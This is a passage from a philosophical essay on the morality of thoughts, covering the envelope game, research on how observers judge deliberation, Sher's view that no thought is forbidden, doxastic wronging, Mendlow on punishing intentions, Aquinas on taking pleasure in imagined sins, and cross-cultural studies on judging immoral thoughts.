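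If the owner dismisses any guard who opens an envelope or lets the thieves in, she can cheat only once. That would bring her 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.8 on average, which is less than the 10 she would earn from honest work, so she does better to leave the envelopes sealed and guard the museum. If he dismisses her only for letting the thieves in, she loses nothing by opening every envelope. She will turn down the small bribes to keep her job, but she will take the 50 when she finds it, because it is more than she would earn by staying honest. The owner can then expect to lose about 5.8 over her whole employment, whereas he would gain 10 from a guard who never looks.

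Hoffman and colleagues give the general conditions. Cooperation without looking is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, if

*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *p*·*c*ₗ + (1 − *p*)·*c*ₕ

The left side is what the continuing relationship is worth to Player 1, and the right side is the average temptation. If she is free to look, cooperation is an equilibrium only when *a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *c*ₕ, so the relationship has to be worth more than the largest temptation. The results for the guard depend on the numbers as follows:

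| Case | Value of the job | Average bribe | Largest bribe | Honesty that can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | 6.8 | 50 | Only without looking |
| The large bribe is 8 | 10 | 2.6 | 8 | With or without looking |
| The large bribe comes on 4 nights in 10 | 10 | 21.2 | 50 | None |
| The chance of another night is 80% | 5 | 6.8 | 50 | None |

With the original payoffs, the guard can be honest without looking if the large bribe comes on at most one night in six. If it came less often than one night in 21, the owner would profit on balance even from a guard who took it, and wouldn't need to care whether she looked. The argument therefore applies to temptations that are large, fairly rare and very harmful to the other person. Hoffman and colleagues suggest selling a child or betraying a country as examples, and admit that nobody has yet shown that taboos tend to concern such temptations.

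The game also does not guarantee that trust will develop. A guard who always cheats and an owner who always ends the relationship are also in equilibrium, whatever the numbers. In computer simulations in which successful strategies spread, some populations settled on cooperation without looking and others on mutual distrust. The simulations do support the theory in one respect, because they show that nobody has to calculate the best strategy. A feeling that looking is wrong might spread through learning or inheritance because people who have it do well.

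The players don't need a long relationship either. Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, studied a single encounter in which Player 2 sees whether Player 1 looked and can leave before she acts. In their version the low temptation is worth less to her than cooperating, so only the high one is a danger. Cooperation without looking is then the outcome if

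(*c*ₕ − *a*)/(*c*ₕ − *c*ₗ) ≤ *p* < −*d*ₕ/(*b* − *d*ₕ)

where *d*ₕ is what Player 2 gets if she gives in to the high temptation. If cooperation pays her 3, the temptations are 1 and 8, and Player 2 gains 2 from cooperation and loses 18 from a betrayal at the high temptation, the condition holds when the high temptation turns up in more than 10% and at most about 29% of encounters.

Hoffman and colleagues apply the game to sacred values. They argue that someone who calculates how much he could sell his own child for can't be trusted with other people's children, even if he decides not to sell. Onlookers' disgust keeps them from dealing with him and shows others that they would never make such a calculation themselves.

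This is a better defence of refusing to deliberate than Anscombe gave, because it explains what the refusal is good for. But it only supports refusing to look inside one particular envelope. The guard can read any number of books about museum theft, and discuss in a seminar whether a large enough bribe would justify taking it, without learning what the thieves are offering tonight. An employer might find her reading list alarming, but reading those books is different from looking inside the envelope.

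The argument also fits Robert less well than it first seems to, because the envelope contains Player 1's own gain, whereas Robert is thinking about equipment and doctors for the hospital. Hoffman and colleagues say that voters want a politician to count the deaths before invading a country, and object only when he counts the effect on his own re-election. By that standard, Robert is considering the right things, at least if the new equipment would help other patients. Perhaps people who condemn him suspect that he is thinking about his budget or his career instead.

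### How observers read hesitation

*Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea in two economic games played for money. In one, participants could choose whether to find out exactly what helping another player would cost them. In the other, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. Participants were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they had made the decision. Players also trusted people who had helped in this way more than helpers who had calculated, and the uncalculating helpers were in fact more trustworthy.

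This support has since weakened. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, retested one central result of the paper with 1,826 people, compared with 735 in the original. FORRT's public atlas of replications lists the attempt as a failure in its entry *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*. Holzmeister and colleagues warn that the outcome of replicating one result may not apply to a paper's other results, so some of the findings may still be sound.

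Hoffman and colleagues also used their game to explain why people cooperate more when they decide quickly. But when Bouwmeester and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on this in many laboratories, their results were consistent with time pressure having no effect on cooperation, so the effect the game was meant to explain may not exist.

There is better evidence that observers care how long other people take to decide. In *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character* (2012), Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro had 119 people read about Justin and Nate, who each find a wallet full of cash in a car park. Justin decides quickly, and Nate decides only after long, careful thought. Some participants learned that both men handed in the wallets, and the rest learned that both kept the money. Participants judged Justin's character to be better than Nate's when both men handed in the wallets, and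 worse when both kept the money. They also thought Justin was more certain than Nate, and this difference accounted statistically for the difference in how they judged the two men's characters.

The researchers based a second experiment on a trade that most people find abhorrent. Pamela, who struggles to support two children, works for a rich bachelor whose interest in her son makes her uneasy. He offers to adopt the boy and triple her salary. The 553 students who read the story thought worse of her if she accepted after three seconds than if she took three days. They thought slightly better of her if she refused after three seconds rather than three days, though the difference was small enough that chance could explain it (*p* = 0.09). They also thought a Pamela who refused at once cared more about protecting her child, relative to the money, than one who took three days.

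These results conflict with the hospital experiment, in which thinking for a long time counted against Robert even when he chose the money. Critcher and colleagues therefore gave 181 students the version of that story in which Johnny dies, with the original wording and questions about punishing Robert. This published direct replication of part of the experiment produced the opposite result. On a scale from 1 to 9, students were more punitive towards Robert when he quickly decided to let the boy die (4.15) than when he agonised first (3.39).

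In a modified version, participants compared two directors and rated the moral character of each, with higher scores meaning better character. The director who quickly decided to let Johnny die scored 5.19, and the one who decided slowly scored 6.13. When both directors saved him, the quick one scored slightly higher, 7.21 to 6.98.

The two research teams agree that people think less of a man who hesitates before doing the right thing, but they disagree about a man who hesitates before doing the wrong thing. If merely considering a child's death in exchange for money were an offence, a man who considered it for longer should always look worse. In the later results, he looks better if he goes on to do the wrong thing, presumably because his hesitation suggests that part of him objected. Observers seem to have treated deliberation as evidence about his motives, which can count for or against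 him.

Observers who judge people by how long they take to decide can mistake an honest effort to work out what is right for a temptation to do wrong. Critcher and colleagues point out that a person may take a long time because the issue is new to him, and that people who feel strongly about abortion or gay rights, having thought about them for years, may be unfairly suspicious of someone who still needs to think.

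### When the rule is bad

Even if people who refuse to look earn trust, they earn it whether the rule they keep is good or bad. A gangster who would never consider talking to the police is a safer accomplice than one who wonders about the reward. He and his boss could be the two players in the envelope game, and the payoffs would not include the harm to the people they rob.

*Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which people decide whether to contribute to a common project and observers use those contributions to judge whom to trust. Whether this arrangement lasts does not depend on how much the contributions benefit everyone else. People could keep demanding contributions that help nobody, as they do with some displays of loyalty, and could reject even honest excuses.

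Hoffman and colleagues argue from their own theory that policies forbidding taboo trade-offs, such as bans on euthanasia, are bad for society, because people who campaign for the bans gain a reputation for being trustworthy while the harm falls on everyone else. Their argument about euthanasia is too hasty, since a ban might also protect patients from pressure to die. But it shows that someone can fully accept the trust argument and still think a particular taboo should be dropped. Smart's complaint about rule worship has some force here, because whether a rule deserves such loyalty depends on what would happen without it, and a person who never considers that question is poorly placed to answer it.

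A community could let some people examine its rules while everyone else follows them without question. Most professions already do something like this. A hospital expects its nurses never to consider hastening a patient's death to free a bed, but it may also employ an ethicist who lectures on the subject. This arrangement works only if the hospital can distinguish someone who is teaching about the act from someone who is tempted to do it.

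### Options that never come to mind

Nobody can consider every option. A driver whose car breaks down on the way to the airport could call a friend, take a taxi, sell the car in exchange for a lift, hijack another vehicle or try to levitate. Most drivers think of the friend and the taxi and never consider the hijacking. Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman (2017) investigated whether people's first impression of what is possible excludes immoral acts.

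As Phillips explains in TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, participants read short stories of this kind and judged whether various actions, 144 in all, were possible. Half had only 1.5 seconds for each answer, and the others could take as long as they liked. Participants who had time to reflect rarely called an immoral or irrational action impossible, but those who had to hurry did so almost 40% of the time. For ordinary actions such as taking a taxi, the time limit made no real difference.

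Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, found the same effect in a registered report, a study whose plan a journal reviews before the researchers collect data. This makes the finding more reliable than those from the experiments on trust. According to a first-person summary on Imperfect Cognitions (2017), something similar happens when people judge what others could, might or may do, so the effect isn't limited to the word "possible".

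Cushman told the Harvard Gazette (2017) that when ordinary people call something impossible, they are trying to decide what to do, unlike scientists, who try to describe the world with perfect accuracy. In his view, it is practical for people to dismiss immoral and irrational actions together and focus on those worth considering. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) developed this into a general theory in *How we know what not to think*. They propose that, out of infinitely many possible actions, people by default consider those that are likely to occur and generally valuable, and that this bias probably exists because it helps people make decisions.

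Something similar happens even with trivial matters. In an experiment reported in *What Comes to Mind?*, people gave the first number they thought of for things like the hours of television a person could watch in a day. Their answers tended to fall between what they thought was average and what they thought was ideal.

If the theory is right, certain acts never occur to Williams's man because his mind is doing what minds generally do, not because he is squeamish or obtuse. This also saves him a lot of trouble. *If Veganism Is Not a Choice*, an essay that draws on the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, gives the example of someone deciding how to spend an idle afternoon. They may think of a walk, a film or a visit to a friend, but not of burning parked cars or making fun of homeless people, and nobody normally calls this a failure of imagination. The essay adds that imagination can restrict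 people's options as well as broaden them. The same habit of mind that stops people from considering arson could also stop them from considering a meal without meat.

This makes it hard to treat the default as a guide to what deserves thought. The hurried participants also said that it was impossible to sell the car in exchange for a lift, which would be foolish but hardly immoral. They were leaving out whatever seemed a poor use of their time. People might therefore rule out an unfamiliar act that is right as quickly as a familiar one that is wrong.

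People can also overrule the default, and in the experiment having time to think was enough. Phillips suggests in Medical Xpress' *The impossibility of immorality* (2017) that people switch between two ways of thinking. They use one to govern their own actions and think about the people close to them, and the other to contemplate immoral behaviour in others, because it would be a terrible idea never to consider that something bad might happen.

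However, reflection may not undo all the effects of the default. Phillips and Cushman also studied judgements about whether a person was forced to act as he did, and Imperfect Cognitions reports that these depended on the quick, implicit sense of what was possible, not the more reflective one. A juror might therefore feel that a defendant had no choice just because the alternatives were immoral and never seemed possible to the juror. Jurors who deliberately imagined those alternatives would be better placed to judge him. Designing the study also required deliberately imagining immoral acts, such as the hijacking.

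## The view that no thought is morally forbidden

In *A Wild West of the Mind*, George Sher (2021) argues that moral rules do not apply to what goes on inside a person's head. The psychologists who thought up the hijacking had a good reason to imagine it, but on Sher's view they didn't need one. He holds that vile fantasies, biased beliefs and hateful attitudes are permissible as long as nobody acts on them. Swenson (2023) notes in *Risky Thoughts* that the view also covers intentions, so it implies that a man who has firmly decided to commit a murder tomorrow has not yet done anything wrong.

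Sher allows some criticism of thoughts, as Director (2022) explains in *The Sheriff in Our Minds*, a reply to an earlier article by Sher. Robert, the hospital director, might enjoy imagining Johnny's death, or believe without evidence that the boy's parents are exaggerating his illness. Sher can call the fantasy a sign of bad character and the belief unjustified. He denies only that Robert has violated a moral obligation. He also accepts that thoughts affect the morality of actions. Pushing a man to save him from a train is morally different from pushing him to hurt him, even if the shove is the same.

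### Harm, victims and character

The most obvious reason to forbid a thought is that it might lead to harm. A hateful thought can move someone to act, come out in conversation, or be discovered against the thinker's will. Sher adds that if mind-reading ever becomes possible, private thoughts could do harm that way too. He argues that the harm a thought turns out to cause can't make it wrong to have had it. That leaves the risk of harm, which people can judge in advance. Sher considers several kinds of harm, from hurt feelings to physical damage, and concludes that some thoughts come close to being too risky but none is.

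Sher's argument relies partly on self-control. Someone who secretly despises a group may be too principled or too prudent to show it, and may be no more likely than anyone else to mistreat its members. Psychologists would have to determine how far this holds for people who dwell on violent fantasies. Sher also points out that the thinker can always decide not to act.

Swenson answers with a story about Peter, who hides a gun in a restaurant bathroom. In one version, there is an 80% chance that Michael will retrieve it and commit a murder. In another, there is an 80% chance that Peter himself will. Swenson thinks hiding the gun is about equally wrong in both. If Peter had to hide it either for a murderous automaton with a 1% chance of killing someone or for himself with a 99% chance, he should obviously choose the automaton. Peter's power to change his mind matters only because it makes the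 murder less likely, and the 99% already includes that effect. If Swenson is right, Sher can't rely on the final say and has to show that the risks are low.

Another reason to forbid a thought is that it might wrong the person it is about. Sher replied in the earlier article that the figures we imagine are only "shadow people", and that nobody can have obligations to a shadow. In the book he also examines Immanuel Kant's idea that each rational agent is an end in himself, and Thomas Scanlon's contractualism, which bases morality on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. He finds no convincing argument in either for forbidding a thought. His reply about shadows applies better to human beings than to digital persons, who might be capable of mindcrime.

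Sher also rejects an argument from character. According to many virtue ethicists, an act is wrong if a virtuous person would not do it. Virtuous people also think and feel in certain ways, so it may seem to follow that vicious thoughts are wrong too. Sher objects that moral reasons are supposed to be very strong, and that anyone who argues this way has to explain why a thought's viciousness gives us such a strong reason not to have it. He finds no such explanation in eudaemonism, which ties virtue to a flourishing life, or in Platonism, which ties it to an independent standard of goodness.

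Director compares two men who are equally pleasant to everyone they meet, although one secretly accepts Nazi ideology. The secret Nazi is plainly the worse person, and Director thinks the only explanation is that the man does something wrong by endorsing those ideas. But a coward who has never been in danger also has a bad character, even though he hasn't yet done anything cowardly. Secret Nazism could be a defect of the same kind.

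Director also argues that a malicious thought cannot make an action worse unless the thought is already wrong by itself. A boxer who hits his Jewish opponent partly out of hatred behaves worse than one who only wants to win, so Director concludes that the hatred must be wrong even when the boxer doesn't act on it. This principle is too strong. Saying "I'll be there at noon" is not wrong, and staying at home usually isn't either, but someone who says it and then stays at home has broken a promise.

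### What a ban would cost

Sher also makes a positive case for the view, arguing that moral rules about thoughts greatly burden the people who accept them. Suppose it is wrong for a man to think of shooting a particular enemy. He would then have to avoid dwelling on what the enemy did to him, remembering films in which similar people get shot, or thinking about their next meeting while he is at the gun range. Each of these thoughts is innocent, but any of them might lead to the forbidden one. The prohibition spreads, in Sher's phrase, "like dye in the water". Nobody can predict where a train of thought will go, so a person who takes the rule seriously has to watch all his thoughts and can't pursue any of them wholeheartedly.

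This view matters for moral exploration because a forbidden thought may be a belief. If it were wrong to believe that Robert may let Johnny die, a student would have a reason to avoid any argument that might persuade her, including arguments she needs to examine to understand why he may not. Sher says that people who accept such limits lose knowledge, give up authorship of their own beliefs, lose touch with parts of their personalities and become less interesting, even to themselves. He compares thinking to conversation, in which people afraid of giving offence stick to safe subjects and make little intellectual progress. He thinks the same happens to people who are this guarded with themselves.

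Director replies that a rule against an action also spreads to whatever leads to that action. If murder is wrong, it is also wrong to buy a gun knowing that this will probably lead to murder, or to drive down an enemy's street knowing that this will bring on a murderous rage. Nobody concludes that murder must be permissible. Director admits that people may have less control over moving from one thought to the next than from one action to the next, but he regards this as a difference of degree. The difference could still be large, since most people can drive home another way more easily than they can stop remembering an insult.

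Swenson has a better answer, which starts from Sher's own comparison with unguarded conversation. Some remarks are wrong even in an unguarded conversation, but such conversations are valuable enough to justify the risk that someone will make one. The same could be true of thinking. Swenson therefore proposes three modest rules. People should not deliberately take up a thought they know is excessively risky. If they find themselves having one, they should try to think about something else. And every few weeks, they should consider whether their thoughts are falling into risky patterns. His example is a professor who has told himself for years, often just before class, that his students are over-privileged brats who don't deserve his attention. The professor will very likely end up teaching badly, and he could at least occasionally think about what is admirable about his students.

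These rules would do much less harm than Sher fears. They apply only to thoughts whose risk the thinker already knows, so they would restrict the professor's familiar grievance but hardly ever a new idea. They would work less well for someone from a strict religious community who feels certain that doubt is excessively risky. Swenson's rule covers only what a person knows, so it doesn't apply to this believer if he is mistaken. But mistaken certainty feels the same as knowledge, so he might follow the rule anyway and avoid the inquiry that could correct him.

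Coates (2023), in *A Defense of Weak Moralism*, doubts that mental freedom clearly outweighs other values. He argues that valuing anything puts rational constraints on a person's private states of mind. A mother who values her daughter, for example, can't be indifferent to whether the girl is safe. This is plausible as a claim about what the mother feels and wants, but it hardly limits what she may imagine, since frightened parents picture their children's deaths because they love them.

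### Wronging someone by what one believes

The strongest challenge to Sher concerns beliefs about particular people. In *Doxastic Wronging*, Basu and Schroeder (2018) describe someone with a long history of alcohol problems who has been sober for eight months. He drinks nothing at a reception and comes home proud of himself, but a visiting speaker has spilled wine on his sleeve. His wife smells it, and he can see from her eyes that she thinks he has been drinking. He understands how she could reasonably think so, but it still hurts.

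Basu and Schroeder argue that the wife's belief itself wrongs him, and they support this by asking what she could apologise for. She might apologise for not asking about the wine before she made up her mind, or for letting her suspicion show, but neither apology would satisfy him if she still believed he had been drinking. He would want her to be sorry for the belief itself. They call wronging someone by what one believes about them doxastic wronging, from the Greek word for belief, and think it is also part of what is wrong with racism.

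People have some control over when they make up their minds. This counts against the reply that they can't control their beliefs because beliefs depend on the evidence they happen to have. Schroeder (2018), in *When Beliefs Wrong*, observes that someone with a peanut allergy can easily wait for more evidence before concluding that a sandwich contains almond butter. People need more evidence when a mistake would be harmful, and Schroeder counts moral harms among the relevant ones. The wife therefore needs better evidence than a smell and a bad history, even if evidence of that quality would be enough for a belief about the weather.

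This also reduces the conflict with Sher's concern about knowledge. Basu and Schroeder hold that a belief never wrongs anyone if the evidence for it is good enough, so nobody would have to give up a belief that met the higher standard. But that standard would depend partly on whom a mistake would hurt, and many philosophers think only considerations bearing on a belief's truth can justify it.

*There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* distinguishes the wife's belief from the actions and attitudes that go with it, any of which might wrong her husband instead. Perhaps he is hurt by her distrust rather than her belief. The question about apologies can't settle which it is, because a wife who keeps the belief will probably keep the distrust too.

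Even if Basu and Schroeder are right, their argument applies much more easily to belief than to supposition or fiction. The wife might ask herself, "What if he has been drinking?", and look more closely at the sleeve. Or she might be a novelist who writes a chapter in which a husband very like hers comes home drunk. Schroeder holds that a belief wrongs someone only if it is false and diminishes him, which roughly means that it understates his contribution as an agent. Beliefs can do this because of their ordinary role. The wife relies on hers when she decides how to treat her husband, and they are part of what the relationship consists of. She doesn't rely on a supposition in this way, and she has made no mistake if it is untrue. Supposing something is also often how an inquiry starts. *Belief, blame, and inquiry* (2023) adds that forming a belief closes an inquiry, whereas merely becoming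 more or less confident does not.

The argument also doesn't seem to apply to many moral beliefs. A student who concludes that Robert may keep the million dollars has a view about what hospitals owe their patients, but she has not misjudged anything Johnny did. If she decided that some children matter less because of their race, her belief would be much closer to the ones Basu and Schroeder have in mind.

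### When a thought deserves punishment

Under an old maxim of criminal law, the state must not punish people for their thoughts. Jurists usually explain it by saying that mere thoughts are harmless, innocent or impossible to prove. Gabriel Mendlow, in *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?* (2018), argues that none of these explanations covers every case. An intention to kill may be as dangerous as reckless driving if a competent person with the means to kill forms it after long reflection. It is also culpable, since the intended victim could resent it and demand an apology. The state can sometimes prove an intention, too. American law makes it a crime to take a car by force while willing to kill the owner if necessary, and prosecutors may use the carjacker's diary to prove that willingness.

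Mendlow's own explanation combines two principles. He argues that the state may punish a type of offence only if it may, in principle, use force to stop that offence simply because it is wrong. The police may seize stolen goods from a thief, for example, and the courts may punish him. Mendlow also holds that people have a right to mental integrity, meaning freedom from direct and forcible manipulation of their minds. The police would violate this right if they gave a would-be murderer a drug to remove his intention just because the intention was wrong. Since they may not remove it on that ground, the courts may not punish him for it, and doing so would be an indirect form of mind control.

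The right is not absolute, and Mendlow thinks the police may use a stun grenade to disrupt a terrorist's intention to set off a bomb, because their aim is to protect the public. He also admits that he has not fully justified either principle, and argues mainly that existing law presupposes both. Wallace-Wolf (2021), in *Think Again*, gives a more direct reason, which is that people have a fundamental moral interest in thinking, and that thinking includes believing and intending whatever seems warranted to them, even when it is odious.

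### Three reasons to leave Robert alone

Suppose that Robert enjoys picturing Johnny's death and never does anything about it. On Sher's view, he has done nothing wrong. This differs from saying that his thought is wrong but nobody else's business, or that it is wrong, and perhaps other people's business, but that nobody may punish him for it. Mendlow doesn't accept Sher's view as a general rule, because he thinks that some thoughts deserve punishment. The Freedom Center's *George Sher* explains that Sher's book is about moral restrictions that people internalise, not censorship or thought control, so punishment isn't his main concern.

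These claims have different consequences for thought monitoring. Sher's claim doesn't rule it out by itself. If Robert's fantasy is not wrong, nobody has grounds to blame or punish him for it, but a monitor might still treat it as evidence of what he will do next, just as the police may watch a man who legally buys a large amount of fertiliser.

If the fantasy is wrong but private, reading it is an intrusion, whatever the person reading it does next. The story of the spilled wine gives this position some support. If the wife owes an apology, she owes it to her husband, and a neighbour who demanded one on his behalf would be meddling. Someone who operates a thought monitor is in the neighbour's position, and may also repeat the wife's mistake by concluding from a passing idea that Robert is dangerous. The claim to privacy is weaker when lives are at risk. Mendlow writes that it is everyone's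 business when someone knowingly creates an impermissible risk, even if the risk exists only in that person's head.

If the fantasy is wrong but not punishable, nobody may use a monitor to penalise Robert or to change his mind by force. Mendlow's argument goes no further than this. He says that the state may question someone who intends a crime and keep him under surveillance without violating his mental integrity. He even sees no barrier in principle to detaining people for their thoughts alone if nothing else would protect the public, though he doubts that a state could ever show that nothing else would. He also imagines a device that reliably detects evil intentions and removes them without other damage, and his objection is to the removal. This limit may not protect a digital person much, because someone with enough access to read a mind on a computer might also be able to alter it.

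### Rehearsing cruelty and making plans

Sher's view is hard to accept about a man who spends his evenings, year after year, imagining in loving detail how he would torment a colleague, even if he is always courteous at work and nobody ever finds out. Director describes a similar case, in which all of Alastair's friends constantly fantasise about grotesque ways of killing him, though they will never do it and he will never know. Director thinks that Alastair is worse off than a man whose friends think well of him, just as a husband is worse off if his wife is secretly unfaithful. Alastair wants his friends to think well of him, so their fantasies harm him by frustrating a reasonable desire. Sher's remark about shadow people doesn't help much here, because the friends would say that they are thinking of the real Alastair.

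Alastair's friends spend hours imagining his death. Something has certainly gone wrong in his life, but the problem may be that they hate him. Suppose instead that one of them is a crime writer who is devoted to him and invents a grotesque new way to kill him for every book. She spends as many hours imagining his death as the others do, and he seems to have no complaint against her. If so, imagining his death doesn't in itself wrong him. Thomas Aquinas would have pointed to the pleasure the others take in the thought of it.

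The appeal to frustrated desires also counts too many thoughts as wrong. A devout father may badly want his daughter never to doubt their religion, but it would be strange to say that she wrongs him by doubting it in private. Director could answer that the father's desire is unreasonable, but then someone has to decide which desires about other people's thoughts are reasonable, and people in the father's community would probably side with him.

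Sher can say that the man who imagines tormenting his colleague is cruel, and that he would be better off spending his time differently. Many people will find this too mild. They may be right, but neither the risk of harm nor Alastair's complaint gives them a secure argument if the man really keeps the fantasy to himself.

Sher's view is much less plausible once the man begins to plan. Mendlow, following the legal philosopher Antony Duff, notes that a fantasy can be complete in thought, whereas an intention that never leads to action is frustrated. If the colleague moves abroad, the fantasist can carry on as before, but the planner has to travel there or give up. Someone who intends to kill has committed himself to watching for an opportunity and taking it when it comes. He is also less likely to reconsider the more he has invested in the decision. Sher replies that the planner can still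 back out, but Swenson's story about Peter's gun shows that this helps little if he probably won't.

It can be difficult to tell when a fantasy has become a plan. The man may notice that his colleague walks home alone on Thursdays, a detail that would be useful for either a fantasy or a plan. Mendlow cites a 2015 American appeal, known as the "Cannibal Cop" case, on how difficult and important it is for courts to distinguish fantasy from true intention.

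A defender of Sher could concede that intentions can be wrong and keep most of the rest of the view. People would be free to suppose, imagine and fantasise about anything, but someone who resolved to commit a murder would already have done wrong. This would restrict moral exploration hardly at all, since nobody has to intend a murder to find out whether it would be justified. By Sher's own reasoning, however, a ban on intending murder would extend to the thoughts that lead to it, likely including the man's evening fantasies. Sher's defender would then need Swenson's reply that a duty to avoid every such thought would be too demanding unless the thoughts were very dangerous.

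## The view that the purpose and manner of a thought decide

Alastair's hateful friends and the crime writer who is devoted to him all imagine his murder in detail. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, would have asked what each of them enjoys about it. He discusses this question in an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, online at CCEL as *Whether consent to delectation is a mortal sin* ("delectation" is an old word for pleasure). Some theologians held that deliberately enjoying the thought of a sin was only a venial, or lesser, sin, while others held that it was a mortal sin, which cuts the sinner off from God. Aquinas argues that each side was right about a different kind of pleasure.

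Aquinas's example is fornication. A man who thinks about it may take pleasure in the thought itself or in the act he is imagining. Enjoying only the thought is a venial sin if he has no purpose in thinking it, and no sin if he has one, such as preaching or disputing about the subject. Aquinas believes that people take pleasure only in what suits their desires, so if the man enjoys the imagined act, his desire inclines towards it. This pleasure is a venial sin before he consents to it. Deliberately consenting to it is a mortal sin, even if he never decides to act and holds back only because a higher authority forbids it. Aquinas says the same about murder.

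Readers who don't share Aquinas's theology can still use the distinction. Suppose three people are thinking about poison. A crime novelist works out how a guest could poison the host at a dinner party, and is delighted to find a method that the detective will miss until the last chapter. A moral philosopher constructs the best argument she can for poisoning a tyrant, and enjoys working out a difficult step. A man with a grudge imagines a colleague being poisoned, and enjoys her agony. On Aquinas's account, the two women have done nothing wrong, but the man has sinned gravely if he consents to his pleasure.

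On this view, a person who has a purpose isn't thinking idly, but the purpose doesn't excuse pleasure in the wrong itself. If the philosopher looks forward to the part where the tyrant chokes, she can't defend that pleasure by saying she has a paper to write. The man with the grudge could think about the same poisoning innocently if he were trying to understand why he hates his colleague so much. The view is therefore more permissive than Anscombe's about following an argument for a terrible act, and stricter than Sher's, which would count the man's enjoyment as at most a flaw in his character.

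### Whether a fantasy shows a desire

The charge against the man with the grudge depends on Aquinas's claim that people enjoy only what suits their desires. Some philosophers, including Christopher Cherry in *The Inward and the Outward* (1985), allow exceptions. Cherry distinguishes surrogate fantasies, which stand in for something the person would like to happen, from autonomous ones, which the person has no wish to see come true. One of his examples of a surrogate is Hetty Sorrel's daydream about a young man she cannot have, in George Eliot's *Adam Bede*. But he also notes that some people prefer a sexual fantasy to sex with a partner, so their fantasy isn't a substitute for anything.

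McCormick (2020), in *The Value of a Free and Wandering Mind*, tries to tell the two kinds apart. She imagines a genie who offers to make a fantasy real. Someone who has enjoyed the idea of murdering an ex might decline, but McCormick admits that this wouldn't prove he had no desire to do it. He might want to murder the ex but want even more to avoid prison or to be a decent person. She therefore defines a "pure fantasy" as pleasurable imagining without desire, and compares it to enjoying a painting without wanting to own it. She argues that such fantasies should be as free from blame as dreams during sleep.

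The comparison with art makes Aquinas's claim look too strong. A defender could reply that pleasure always reflects some desire, and that the man who fantasises about his ex wants to feel powerful or to be free of an old humiliation. Even if that is true, that desire is not for murder, so the reason for condemning him no longer applies.

Other philosophers keep the link with desire and apply it case by case. An essay on OUPblog argues that it is wrong to fantasise about something when the fantasy feeds an immoral desire. Someone who briefly imagines kicking the boss in the shins after an unpleasant meeting has nothing to worry about. But the essay argues that fantasies a person returns to and refines probably show what the person finds desirable, and that satisfying such a desire in imagination may strengthen it. Bartel and Cremaldi (2017), in *'It's Just a Story'*, reject the philosopher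 Brandon Cooke's claim that people who imagine something immoral because a fiction prompts them to are immune to moral criticism. Cooke had argued that imagining a fiction's content doesn't amount to endorsing it. Young (2025), in *On the Morality of Enjoying Simulated Rape with Robots and by Other Fictional Means*, argues that the medium makes no moral difference by itself, and distinguishes people who enjoy a simulation as a simulation from those who enjoy it as a substitute for the real thing.

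Repetition is weaker evidence of desire than the OUPblog essay suggests. The crime novelist returns to her imagined poisonings for years and refines them carefully because she has a contract for one book a year. A recurring fantasy probably shows that the person wants something, but finding out what may take other evidence.

Aaron Smuts thinks this search for a hidden desire is largely irrelevant. In *The Ethics of Imagination*, an outline for a book, he agrees that imagining terrible things is not wrong in itself. He objects to having a positive attitude towards something bad. He considers that attitude bad in itself, whether or not the person wishes the imagined event were real. He doesn't conclude that everyone with such an attitude deserves blame. A man who dreams every night of torturing people can't help it, but Smuts would still say there is something undesirable about his dreams.

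In one argument, Smuts adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher W. D. Ross to compare two worlds, each with a single survivor of a nuclear war. In one, the survivor spends her free time imagining cats playing with rubber bands on sunny window sills. In the other, the survivor imagines torturing children. No children are left to hurt, yet most people would say the first world is better. McCormick replies that the second survivor may well wish there were children to torture, since nothing in the story rules out a real desire. She also thinks that someone who thinks about little besides torturing children is very different from someone who occasionally has dark thoughts.

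Her first reply is good. If the story added that the survivor would be horrified by the genie's offer, the second world would seem less obviously worse, though probably still a little worse. Even if Smuts is right that it is worse, ranking the two worlds does not show that the survivor has wronged anyone or has a duty to stop. Neither side's argument gives much reason to object to moral exploration, because a person can examine torture at length without enjoying it.

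Smuts also needs to avoid condemning nearly everybody, so he proposes that a fantasy is bad only if it is about something bad in itself. Torture is bad in itself, but sex with one's tennis instructor is bad only if it betrays somebody, so a married person may daydream about the instructor. Many people would disagree with him about the daydream, and their upbringing seems to have a lot to do with it.

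### Mr. B and his colleague

While running for president in 1976, Jimmy Carter, a Protestant, admitted to *Playboy* that he had lusted after women in his heart. He was echoing the Gospel of Matthew, in which Jesus says that a man who looks at a woman lustfully has already committed adultery with her in his heart. Judaism puts more weight on conduct. It treats good and evil inclinations as natural, and a person may even earn credit for overcoming an evil one. Carter's remark led the psychologists Adam Cohen and Paul Rozin to investigate whether ordinary Protestants and Jews differ in the same way.

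They published four studies in 2001, which *Morality of Mentality and Culture* (Wormley, Moon and colleagues, 2025) describes and partly repeats. The participants, between 98 and 196 American undergraduates in each study, judged people who disliked their parents, thought about having an affair, or thought about harming a professor's dog in revenge. Protestants and Jews both condemned immoral behaviour, but Protestants judged people more harshly for immoral thoughts than Jews did.

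The best-known story concerns Mr. B, a recently married man who sometimes "consciously entertains thoughts" about having an affair with an attractive colleague, who would be willing. Jewish students viewed him more favorably than Protestant students did, by 0.71 standard deviations. This means a randomly chosen Jewish student would view him more favorably than a randomly chosen Protestant student about 69% of the time.

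In a registered report, Wormley and colleagues gave the story to 833 people in five countries. The gap between American Jews and American Protestants was almost the same as before, at 0.66 standard deviations. Participants also said how far they agreed that immoral thoughts are as bad as immoral actions, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These were the averages:

| Religious group | United States | Other country |
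|---|---|---|
| Jews | 1.90 | 2.63 (Israel) |
| Nonreligious | 1.90 | 2.75 (China) |
| Catholics | 2.62 | 2.55 (Ireland) |
| Protestants | 3.16 | 4.07 (Brazil) |

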